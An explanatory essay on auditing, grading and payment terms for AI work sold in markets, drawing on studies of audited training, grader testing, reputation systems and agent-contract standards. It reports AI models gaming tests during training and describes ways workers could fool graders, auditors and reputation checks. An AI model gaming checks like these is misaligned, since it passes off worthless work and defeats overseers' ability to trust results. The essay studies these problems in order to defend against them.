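The audits found gaming in 22 of 68 programs, or 32%, but that figure is too high because the audits oversampled suspicious programs. To correct for this, the operator should weight each gamed program found by one divided by its probability of being audited. For example, a gamed program that had a 2% chance of audit counts as 50. With these weights, the estimate is 140 gamed programs, or 14%. Most of the estimated gaming is among programs that looked routine. The estimate is right on average but imprecise, since finding one more gamed program among the routine ones would raise it by five percentage points.

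Weighting cannot correct for work that has no chance of an audit. If the operator never audits jobs with confidential documents, all of them could be gamed without affecting the estimate. Moya and colleagues guarantee that their weighted estimate is right on average only when every accepted answer it covers has some chance of an audit. In a simulation with a small neural network, they fixed in advance which answers auditors could see. When auditors could see few of the wrong answers, many wrong answers remained after training, even though the auditors never made a mistake.

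Every accepted job should have some chance of an audit, because workers who discover which jobs are exempt will game those. Audits require keeping the evidence. In Lin and Zhang's design, the market stores the original request under restricted access until the period for challenging the payment ends.

### What audits achieved in training

Auditing a fraction of the accepted answers can be enough to train a model well. In the digit task, Moya and colleagues used audits to steer training away from wrong answers that the grader had accepted. The model's final answers were correct 97.2% of the time when they audited every accepted answer, 95.2% when they audited a random quarter, and 2.2% when they audited none.

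Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, tested which answers to audit when there isn't enough money to check them all. In their training method, the model answers each question several times, and each answer's reward depends on how it compares with the others. Training therefore reinforces a gamed answer most when few of the others pass. The researchers audited the questions with the fewest passing answers first and penalized gamed answers.

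On programming problems, they began with a model that gamed the tests in about a quarter of its answers. They limited audits to a third of the passing answers and ran each method three times:

| Audit method | Gamed answers late in training |
|---|---|
| Questions with the fewest passes first | Near zero |
| Questions in random order | 36% to 52% |
| Single passing answers at random | 46% to 56% |

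The targeted method also needed about half as many audits as the random methods, because fewer answers passed as gaming disappeared.

The penalty mattered as much as the targeting. A passing answer scored 3.5, an ordinary failure 0.5, and a gamed answer that the audit caught −2.5. When Li and colleagues scored caught answers as ordinary failures instead, targeting worked no better than choosing questions at random.

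In a second task, Li and colleagues applied the one-over-probability weighting again, this time to the penalty. With a 28% chance of audit, a caught answer scored −5.94, to make up for the gamed answers that audits missed. This also reduced gaming, but the model ended 6.1 to 11.8 percentage points less accurate on new problems than with targeted audits. Auditing everything gave results within about two points of the targeted method, so they attribute the lower accuracy to the randomness of the corrections. Both papers rely on audits whose verdicts are correct, and their models are far smaller than those firms would use to produce work for sale.

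### From training to payment

The training results support giving every accepted job some chance of an audit and taking back more than the payment when an audit finds gaming. Auditing the questions with the fewest passes doesn't carry over directly to paid work, because it relies on a training method that compares answers with each other. At a flat price, a gamed program earns $10 however many other workers pass.

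An operator should instead audit most often the jobs where gaming gains the most. With a $50 penalty, the $10 invoice job needs p × d of at least 0.05, while a $1,000 job on which gaming saves $300 needs at least 300 / 1,050, or about 0.29. The larger job therefore needs nearly six times the audit rate, unless the operator raises its penalty.

Becker's rule also divides the penalty by the probability of getting caught, so rarer audits call for larger penalties. A firm can work out from the contract that gaming doesn't pay, but a system that learns only from past income may not discover this if audits are rare. With a $1,000 penalty and an audit rate of 0.33%, a firm that games 100 jobs has about a 72% chance of facing no audit. If it isn't audited and then trains a model on the work that earned the most, it will teach the model to game. More frequent audits with smaller penalties would deter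 such a system sooner, but they cost the operator more.

### Testing the grader before workers do

A grader audit is usually cheaper than finding the same fault through work audits, because the operator can do it before paying anyone. The simplest version is to submit nothing. Rupawalla (2026), in *Bank-World*, did this for all 50 tasks in a benchmark of simulated banking work, which combines software checks with an AI judge. For 45 tasks, the grading rules forced the score to zero. For the other five, he showed only that the score had an upper limit below full marks, ranging from 0.67 to 0.90 across the tasks, and he didn't run the AI judge to find the actual scores. That is acceptable in a benchmark that counts only full marks as success, but an operator with a pass mark of 0.85 could conceivably pay for an empty submission.

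Nearly correct work is a harder test. Rupawalla made 141 faulty versions of the benchmark's multi-turn tasks, in which the agent deals with a simulated bank employee. Some left out a payment, made it twice or got it wrong by one cent, and others obtained the approval too late. The results were:

- 120 failed a check that the correct version passed;
- the simulated bank itself refused eight duplicate actions;
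- six left out something that only the AI judge assesses, so no additional software check failed;
- seven still contained other evidence of the required work.

Rupawalla didn't measure these versions' final scores, so the test shows which faults the software checks can detect, but not how many the whole grader would accept.

A grader audit should also include good work done in unexpected ways. In one banking task, Rupawalla tried a solution that sent separate emails to customers, and the grader rightly gave it full marks. Without such tests, an operator could make a grader look safe by having it reject almost everything.

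Liu, Herath and Petersen (2026), in *ASCEND*, almost published a false result because of a faulty grader. They compared ASCEND, their AI system for running scientific jobs on shared computers, with a general coding agent at writing job requests. Their first grader passed ASCEND ten times out of ten and the general agent six times out of ten. But the grader had trouble reading the general agent's shell scripts, because a script may build a file's location from variables, while a structured job request states it directly. Once they corrected the grader, both agents scored ten out of ten, and the apparent gain of 40 percentage points disappeared. In a market, a grader with the same fault would have rejected four good submissions because of their format.

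Liu and colleagues then tested the corrected grader on 11 known bad submissions and six known good ones. It rejected all 11 bad ones and accepted five of the good ones. The sixth contained a text file that described forbidden actions to warn against them, and the grader misclassified the description as the actions themselves. The result on bad submissions is encouraging but weak evidence. Even if the 11 were a random sample of bad work, a grader that accepted 20% of bad submissions would have about a 9% chance of rejecting them all. Liu and colleagues also corrected the grader using outputs they had already seen, and say it needs a test on new ones.

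They had a similar experience with a program that checks numerical results. They planted ten defects in correct code, and the checker at first caught only six. Three of the misses were mistakes in how they had planted the defects. The fourth was a real fault in the checker, which had relaxed its standard to match a program that had switched to less precise arithmetic. Running the checker on a correct reference solution would never have revealed this fault, because the reference used the right precision.

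Planted defects cover only faults that somebody has thought of. To look for others, an operator can give an AI agent the same access a worker has and ask it to get paid without doing the job. The search works best on jobs with no honest solution, like those in ImpossibleBench. For the invoice job, the operator could withhold the information needed to read the invoices, then examine whatever the grader accepts.

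How much the operator should spend on such a search depends on how much workers would spend looking for shortcuts. A shortcut that saves $3 a job is worth up to $3,000 over 1,000 jobs, so a $50 search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a determined firm would find nothing. The operator could also pay workers to report shortcuts. A worker that expects to use the $3 shortcut on 200 more jobs gains $600 by keeping quiet, minus what it expects to lose to work audits. More frequent audits reduce the reward the operator has to offer.

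### Who checks the auditor

Auditors can game their job too. If an auditor receives $20 for each audit, and a proper audit costs it $15 in time and computation, it can keep that $15 by approving everything unread. Paying it for each fault it finds would give it a reason to invent faults.

An operator can deter careless approval by mixing programs it knows to be gamed into the auditor's work. If 5% of the programs are planted this way, and the auditor loses its $20 fee and another $280 for each one it approves, approving everything loses $15 a job on average, which cancels the saving from not checking. The operator also needs to include programs it knows to be good, or an auditor could pass the test by rejecting everything. Both kinds have to look like ordinary work, as check questions do on crowdsourcing platforms.

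Who chooses and pays the auditor also matters. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied this in a two-year field experiment in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. These auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. The auditors' reports became more accurate, and the plants reduced their pollution. The researchers made these changes to the audits together, so the experiment doesn't establish how much each contributed.

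A seller of AI work that hires its own auditor has the same conflict of interest as those plants, because every gamed job the auditor finds costs the seller money. An operator that keeps the penalties has the opposite conflict, because it makes money from each one. Lin and Zhang try to limit the operator's discretion by using a random number to choose which jobs to audit. The number is published only after the worker has delivered, and anyone can repeat the calculation, so the operator can't secretly spare one worker or pursue another. The operator can still give a dishonest verdict, so Lin and Zhang also propose independent auditors who sign their decisions, which workers can appeal. BeeNet's operator still runs the audits itself.

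Two AI auditors are less independent than they seem if they see the same incomplete evidence. In Rupawalla's benchmark, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 agreed on 96.4% of the criteria they judged in the multi-turn tasks. But the software that prepared the evidence had shortened the records for 780 of the 800 attempts to fit a size limit. If it cut the only sign of a mistake, both judges would have approved the work and agreed with each other.

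## Payment terms and control of the grader

If a worker already has its $10 and nothing else at stake, it loses nothing when an audit proves that its invoice program is only a table of copied answers. The payment terms determine how much the operator can still take from a worker it catches. They also give the operator power over honest workers, because an operator that can withhold money for a fault can also withhold it when there is no fault.

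### What a caught worker can lose

| Payment term | What the operator has to know | How a worker escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Escrow | The grader's verdict | It passes the grader, and the fault appears after release |
| Holding period | Whether a fault appears before release | It delivers work that fails later |
| Bond | Proof of the fault | It spreads one bond over many jobs |
| Recovery of past payments | Proof of the fault, and who has the money now | It withdraws the money and disappears |
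| Partial payment | How good the work is | It delivers junk and keeps the guaranteed part |
| Reputation | A true record of past work under a lasting name | It opens a new account, or games its last few jobs before leaving |

Escrow assures the worker that the buyer can pay, and it protects the buyer by holding the money until the work is graded. But if the grader accepts a table of stored answers, the worker still gets the $10 in escrow, as it would for a program that does the task.

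With a holding period, the operator keeps the payment for some days after accepting the work. Suppose a gamed program has a 5% chance each day of failing in a way the buyer notices. The chance that it has failed is about 30% after a week and 79% after 30 days. As with audits, a 30% chance of losing the $10 is enough to deter gaming, so a week is just long enough. Opening a new account doesn't help the worker, because the operator still holds the money for that job. But honest workers have to wait too. A firm that writes 100 programs a day under a 30-day hold spends $12,000 on computation before its first payment arrives.

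A bond also works against new accounts if the worker has to post one for each job. If a single $50 bond covers an account with 100 open jobs, the worker puts only that $50 at risk by gaming all 100, and gains $300 more than from honest work.

Recovery works best between companies that expect to keep doing business with each other. Intercom, for instance, can cancel an earlier charge on a later bill. If an anonymous worker has withdrawn a $10 payment as cryptocurrency, the operator would have to spend more than $10 to identify the worker before it could get the money back. It could deduct the $10 from the worker's future pay, but that wouldn't recover anything from a worker that plans to stop.

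Partial payment protects honest workers from a wrong verdict but makes gaming safer. If the operator guarantees half the price, a worker caught gaming loses only $5, so deterring gaming takes a 60% chance of getting caught instead of 30%. A worker could also submit an empty file, which costs nothing to make, and keep $5, nearly as much as the $6 profit on an honest program.

### Reputation and new names

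Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar built a simulated labour market, AI-Work, in which language models bid for jobs or train to improve their skills. As Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, describe it, each job gives the worker a performance score y between 0 and 1. The market keeps a running total of good evidence, r, and of bad evidence, s. After each job it multiplies both by a forgetting factor, then adds y to r and 1 − y to s. The worker's public reputation is

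(r + W × a) / (r + s + W)

where a is a starting score based on the community, and W is how much weight that starting score gets. A newcomer has no evidence either way, so its reputation is a.

A worker can limit its punishment by opening a new account. In one validation run, the formula used a forgetting factor of 0.85 and a W of 1. If newcomers start at 0.70, a worker with a long perfect record has a reputation of about 0.96. One worthless job lowers it to 0.83, a second to 0.72 and a third to 0.63, which is below a newcomer's score, so the worker does better to open a new account. The operator could start newcomers lower, but then honest newcomers would find it harder to get their first job. A worker that plans to leave after three more jobs has no reason to care about its reputation.

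The simulated market measures each worker's performance directly, so its reputations are more reliable than ratings built from a grader's verdicts. In this setting, paying each worker its bid multiplied by its performance score led workers to train more than paying a flat fee did, and the market did better overall. In a real market, the same rule would also increase the reward for inflating the score. Publishing the winning prices in the simulation lowered bids and reduced training.

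AI workers can also take on many jobs at once, which lets the best-rated ones dominate. Chiu and colleagues measured this concentration with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1. It fell from 0.70 with one type of job to 0.24 with 64, because the market kept a separate reputation for each. A dominant worker has more future income to lose, but its dominance also makes it hard for an honest newcomer to build a record.

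A worker can also fake a good record by hiring itself from a second account. In *PACT*, a draft standard for contracts between AI agents, Sharma (2026) tries to make this expensive by basing reputation only on jobs that went through escrow and paid fees. But at a 5% fee, 100 fake $10 jobs would cost only $50, which is little if the record brings in better work. Sharma also suggests giving more weight to records with many distinct trading partners. A worker with 100 accounts could fake those too, although each account would tie up money in escrow.

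### Paying for a second look only when it helps

A holding period is more useful if someone checks the work again before releasing the money. Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, work out when a buyer should pay for that second check. In their model, a provider secretly chooses which AI model to run, and better models cost it more:

1. The buyer announces which first results will trigger a second evaluation, and what it will pay for each outcome.
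2. The provider chooses a model and delivers the work.
3. The buyer sees a cheap, rough evaluation, such as the length of the answer or the results of a few tests.
4. If the announced rule calls for it, the buyer pays for a more detailed evaluation.
5. The buyer pays the provider. The payment can be zero but never negative, so the provider has no bond to lose.

The simplest case has two AI models. The bad one costs the provider nothing and is worth nothing to the buyer, while the good one costs $1 and is worth $2. The cheap evaluation looks the same for both, but a $1 inspection reveals which one the provider used. To get the good model, the buyer has to inspect every time and pay the provider $1 when it finds the good one, so it spends $2 to get $2 of value. The inspection uses up the $1 gain that the trade would create if the buyer could trust the provider, and the buyer does no better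 than if it paid nothing and accepted the bad model.

A cheap test that reveals something makes the contract more useful. In an invented example, a bad model costs the provider nothing and a good one costs $3. The good one passes a free test 90% of the time and the bad one 50%. A $2 inspection, independent of the test, passes the good model's work 95% of the time and the bad model's 30%. The table gives the lowest payment that makes the good model worthwhile for the provider:

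| Contract | Payment for passing | Average payment | Average inspection cost | Buyer's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free test only | $7.50 | $6.75 | $0 | $6.75 |
| Free test, and inspect everything | $4.26 | $3.64 | $2.00 | $5.64 |
| Inspect only work that passes the free test | $4.26 | $3.64 | $1.80 | $5.44 |

With only the free test, a provider that uses the bad model still gets paid half the time, so the buyer has to offer a large payment to make the good model more attractive. Inspection makes undeserved payments rarer, so a smaller payment is enough. In this example, inspection is worth buying if it costs less than about $3.46.

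Saig and colleagues prove that a computer can quickly find an optimal contract when the two evaluations are independent and the buyer wants the most expensive model. The contract needs to pay for only one result of the first evaluation and one result of the second. In general, no fast method is likely to get even close to the best contract.

The idea was tested on benchmark data, including a question-answering set of 805 prompts, with three OpenAI models. For question answering, the cheap first check was whether the answer ran to more than 250 characters, and the second check, an inspection, compared the answer with a reference answer from GPT-4 Turbo. Under the best contract, the buyer inspected only short answers and paid $0.47 for each one that beat the reference. The buyer paid $0.03 for each long answer without inspecting it. GPT-4o was then the provider's most profitable choice, and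 the buyer gained $1.00 per answer on average, 14% more than under the best contract without a conditional second check. These figures assume that an answer better than the reference is worth $2 to the buyer.

For bug fixes from SWE-bench, the buyer first ran two tests and could then inspect the work by running eight more. When inspection was cheap, the best contract had the buyer inspect work that passed both of the first tests. At a higher cost, the buyer inspected work that failed both, and at a still higher cost, the buyer didn't inspect at all. All these results are calculations from models' past scores, so no provider responded to the contracts.

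The buyer can also inspect at random. If it inspects half as often and doubles the payment for passing an inspection, the provider's incentive stays the same and the inspection cost halves. The buyer can always save more by repeating this step, so there is no best contract. Saig and colleagues rule this out in two versions of the problem. In one, the buyer can't promise how often it will inspect. In the other, an inspection can only lower the payment, as when an operator pays a flat price and takes money back for faults. Random inspection can still save money in the second version, though not as much.

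### Random error is not gaming

In this model, the provider's hidden choice is which AI model to run. The evaluation is sometimes wrong, but the provider doesn't search for its errors. An operator could add gaming as another choice if it knew how often gaming would pass each check. Suppose, in the invented example, that a gamed program costs nothing, always passes the free test and passes inspection 30% of the time. With the free test alone, no payment makes the good model worthwhile, because gaming is free and passes more often than the good model's work. If work that passes the free test is also inspected, the payment has to rise from $4.26 to $5.41, and the buyer's total cost rises to $6.42.

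This violates the fast methods' assumption that more expensive work is more likely to score well. The operator also can't list a shortcut it hasn't discovered, so it can't set the payment that would deter one. The question-answering contract has a more obvious weakness. Only short answers can earn $0.47, so a provider can instruct a cheaper model to write short answers. That would pay only if those answers beat the reference often enough, which can't be determined from the original data because nobody had tuned the models to this contract.

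### Who decides that the work is done

Several proposed standards would build escrow and bonds into transactions between AI agents. *VCAP* (Stone, 2026) and PACT (Sharma) are Internet-Drafts, working documents that expire after six months unless their authors renew them. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) is a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain. The Agentic Risk Standard comes from *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a research paper with public code.

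| Standard | Status | Who decides that the work is done |
|---|---|---|
| VCAP | Individual draft, revised September 2026 | A verifier to which the marketplace sends the work |
| PACT | Individual experimental draft, revised September 2026 | A verifier who must not be the party holding the money |
| ERC-8183 | Draft, created February 2026 | One evaluator, fixed when the client creates the job, who may be the client |
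| Agentic Risk Standard | Research proposal | An evaluator or arbiter, under criteria in a signed agreement |

In VCAP, the marketplace holds the money and sends the delivered work to the verifier, whose signed verdict determines whether the money is released or refunded. The signature proves who gave the verdict but not that the verdict was right. Stone acknowledges that a marketplace effectively controls the outcome when it selects the verifier. Marketplaces must provide a way to dispute a verdict, but Stone only recommends that they let both sides agree on an outside verifier. A riskier option in the draft would in effect let workers write their own tests if a marketplace allowed it. The worker can tell the verifier which web page to open and what text to look for, or ask it to skip the automatic check.

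PACT separates the party that moves the money from the party that judges the work. Sharma also lists faults in the first draft, from July 2026, that could undermine the grader. That draft released the money on delivery and took it back only if someone proved fraud. A worker that delivered no evidence gave challengers nothing to disprove, so it could keep the money. The buyer could also change the test after both sides had signed, because the contract fixed the test's web address but not its contents. The September draft requires a verdict before payment by default, rejects deliveries without evidence and records a fingerprint of the test.

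Neither version can make up for a bad test in the contract. In the July draft, Sharma stated that the acceptance test governs when it conflicts with the written description. So if the agreed test is the 20 published invoices, a worker that delivers a table of the answers to those invoices has fulfilled the contract. The September draft closes one such gap by requiring completeness tests for jobs that transform data. Without them, a worker asked to convert millions of rows could return one correct row and claim 100% accuracy.

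ERC-8183 gives the evaluator sole power to accept or refuse submitted work. Crapis and colleagues argue that this protects the worker, since the client can't take the money back once work has arrived. The protection disappears if the client is also the evaluator, because the client can then get a refund by refusing the work or waiting until the deadline passes. Under Fin's billing rules, by contrast, silence usually means the seller gets paid, and under VCAP the money stays in escrow until a human decides.

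The Agentic Risk Standard adds insurance for jobs in which an agent handles the buyer's money. In its running example, a user asks an agent to change $10 into Canadian dollars. An insurer charges 20 cents to cover a potential loss and asks the agent to post $1 as security. Hua and colleagues compare this with construction, where an insurer covers the client if a builder fails to perform. A job that risks only the fee, such as the invoice job, has escrow but no insurer, so a buyer who discovers the fault after the fee is released gets no compensation.

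There is little evidence of real use. Noda (2026) says in a company blog post, *ERC-8183 Explained*, that the Ethereum standard had live deployments on three blockchain networks within six weeks, but a deployment can be live without anyone paying for work through it. VCAP has a reference implementation from Stone's own company, SwarmSync.AI.

### Graders who profit from the verdict

A seller that grades its own work gains from false acceptances, while a buyer gains from false rejections if it does the grading. A marketplace that takes 5% of the price of each completed job earns 50 cents when the grader accepts a $10 invoice program, useful or not, and nothing when the grader rejects it. The marketplace has some reason to protect its reputation with buyers, but a strict grader costs it money in the short term. ERC-8183 creates this incentive by allowing a platform to charge a fee only on completed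 jobs. A marketplace could avoid the incentive by charging the same fee whether the grader accepts or rejects the work.

*Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) provides some evidence on buyers who grade, using a simulated market in which AI agents hire each other. The 25 agents, built on five AI models, were given work from a pool of 234 tasks that included data analysis and document editing. The agent that posts a task chooses a bid, receives the work and then decides to pay between 50% and 100% of the winning bid. It can inspect the work but doesn't see the work's true benchmark score.

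Posters paid less than 95% of the bid for 14% of the adequate work (work that scored at least 0.5 out of 1). They could recognise excellent work and obvious failures, but not the cases in between. Among tasks that scored above 0 but below 0.5, the correlation between quality and payment was only 0.16. It isn't clear from the figures how much of the underpayment was misjudgement rather than stinginess. Telling agents to be honest or collaborative didn't consistently reduce underpayment. If 14% of honest invoice workers lost the whole optional half of their price, the average profit across all honest workers would fall from $6 to $5.30.

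Posters with a record of paying well tended to end up richer, with a correlation of 0.44. Liu and colleagues conclude that the *Diagon* market eventually marginalises bad payers. They may be right, but the correlation could also arise because some of the five models are better at both judging work and making money.

Reputation should matter less to workers who don't expect to stay, because they have less to lose. In one version of the market, the researchers replaced three agents every three rounds instead of one every six, and both the quality of work and the agents' wealth fell sharply. This fits the prediction, but faster replacement also broke up trading relationships, which may have contributed to the declines.

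### Outside graders, stakes and collusion

Hiring an outside grader doesn't remove the conflict if the seller alone chooses and pays the grader, as the plants in Gujarat did with their auditors. Letting both sides agree on a grader helps on large contracts. For a $10 job, the operator would probably have to approve a list of graders in advance and pick one at random.

Another approach makes evaluators risk their own money. In the forum thread on *ERC-8183*, one participant proposes that evaluators deposit a stake, wait through a warm-up period and lose the stake if they repeatedly judge badly. The system would assign evaluators at random, favoring those with larger stakes, so the client couldn't choose a friend. A worker who opened 100 evaluator accounts would gain nothing unless it also put up more money.

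Under Becker's rule, if a worker pays an evaluator $1 for each false acceptance and the evaluator has a one in 1,000 chance of getting caught each time, a stake below $1,000 won't deter the evaluator. Showing that a verdict was wrong also requires a better check than the evaluator's own.

Rejection under the Ethereum standard is final. Another participant in the *ERC-8183* thread objects to this, proposes letting three reviewers settle disputes by majority, and has put contracts for this on a test network. A panel makes collusion harder as long as most of the possible reviewers are honest. If a worker controls 20% of them, it controls a randomly chosen single reviewer 20% of the time but a majority of three only about 10% of the time. At 40%, the panel helps much less, because the worker controls a majority 35% of the time, and above 50% the panel does worse than a single reviewer. Reviewers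 that run on the same AI model may also share its mistakes, in which case three of them are little better than one.

In PACT's July draft, jurors who vote with the minority lose part of their stake. This discourages careless voting, but also discourages jurors who notice a subtle shortcut from voting against a majority that missed it. For easier cases, the draft lets anyone challenge a delivery by putting up money, which they lose if the challenge fails. Successful challengers get their costs back plus a small reward, because people who earn nothing from checking tend to stop checking. The reward has to be small, or a worker could have a friend challenge its faulty work to collect the reward.

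The September draft pays the cheated buyer first. By default, any penalty money left over goes to neither side, because a buyer who could profit from a successful challenge would have a reason to invent one. The buyer may still not recover much. In Sharma's example contract, a challenger has only an hour after the verdict. That is long enough to rerun the tests, but probably not long enough for an unusual invoice to come in. By the time one does, the seller already has its $180, and the bond meant to compensate the buyer is $18.
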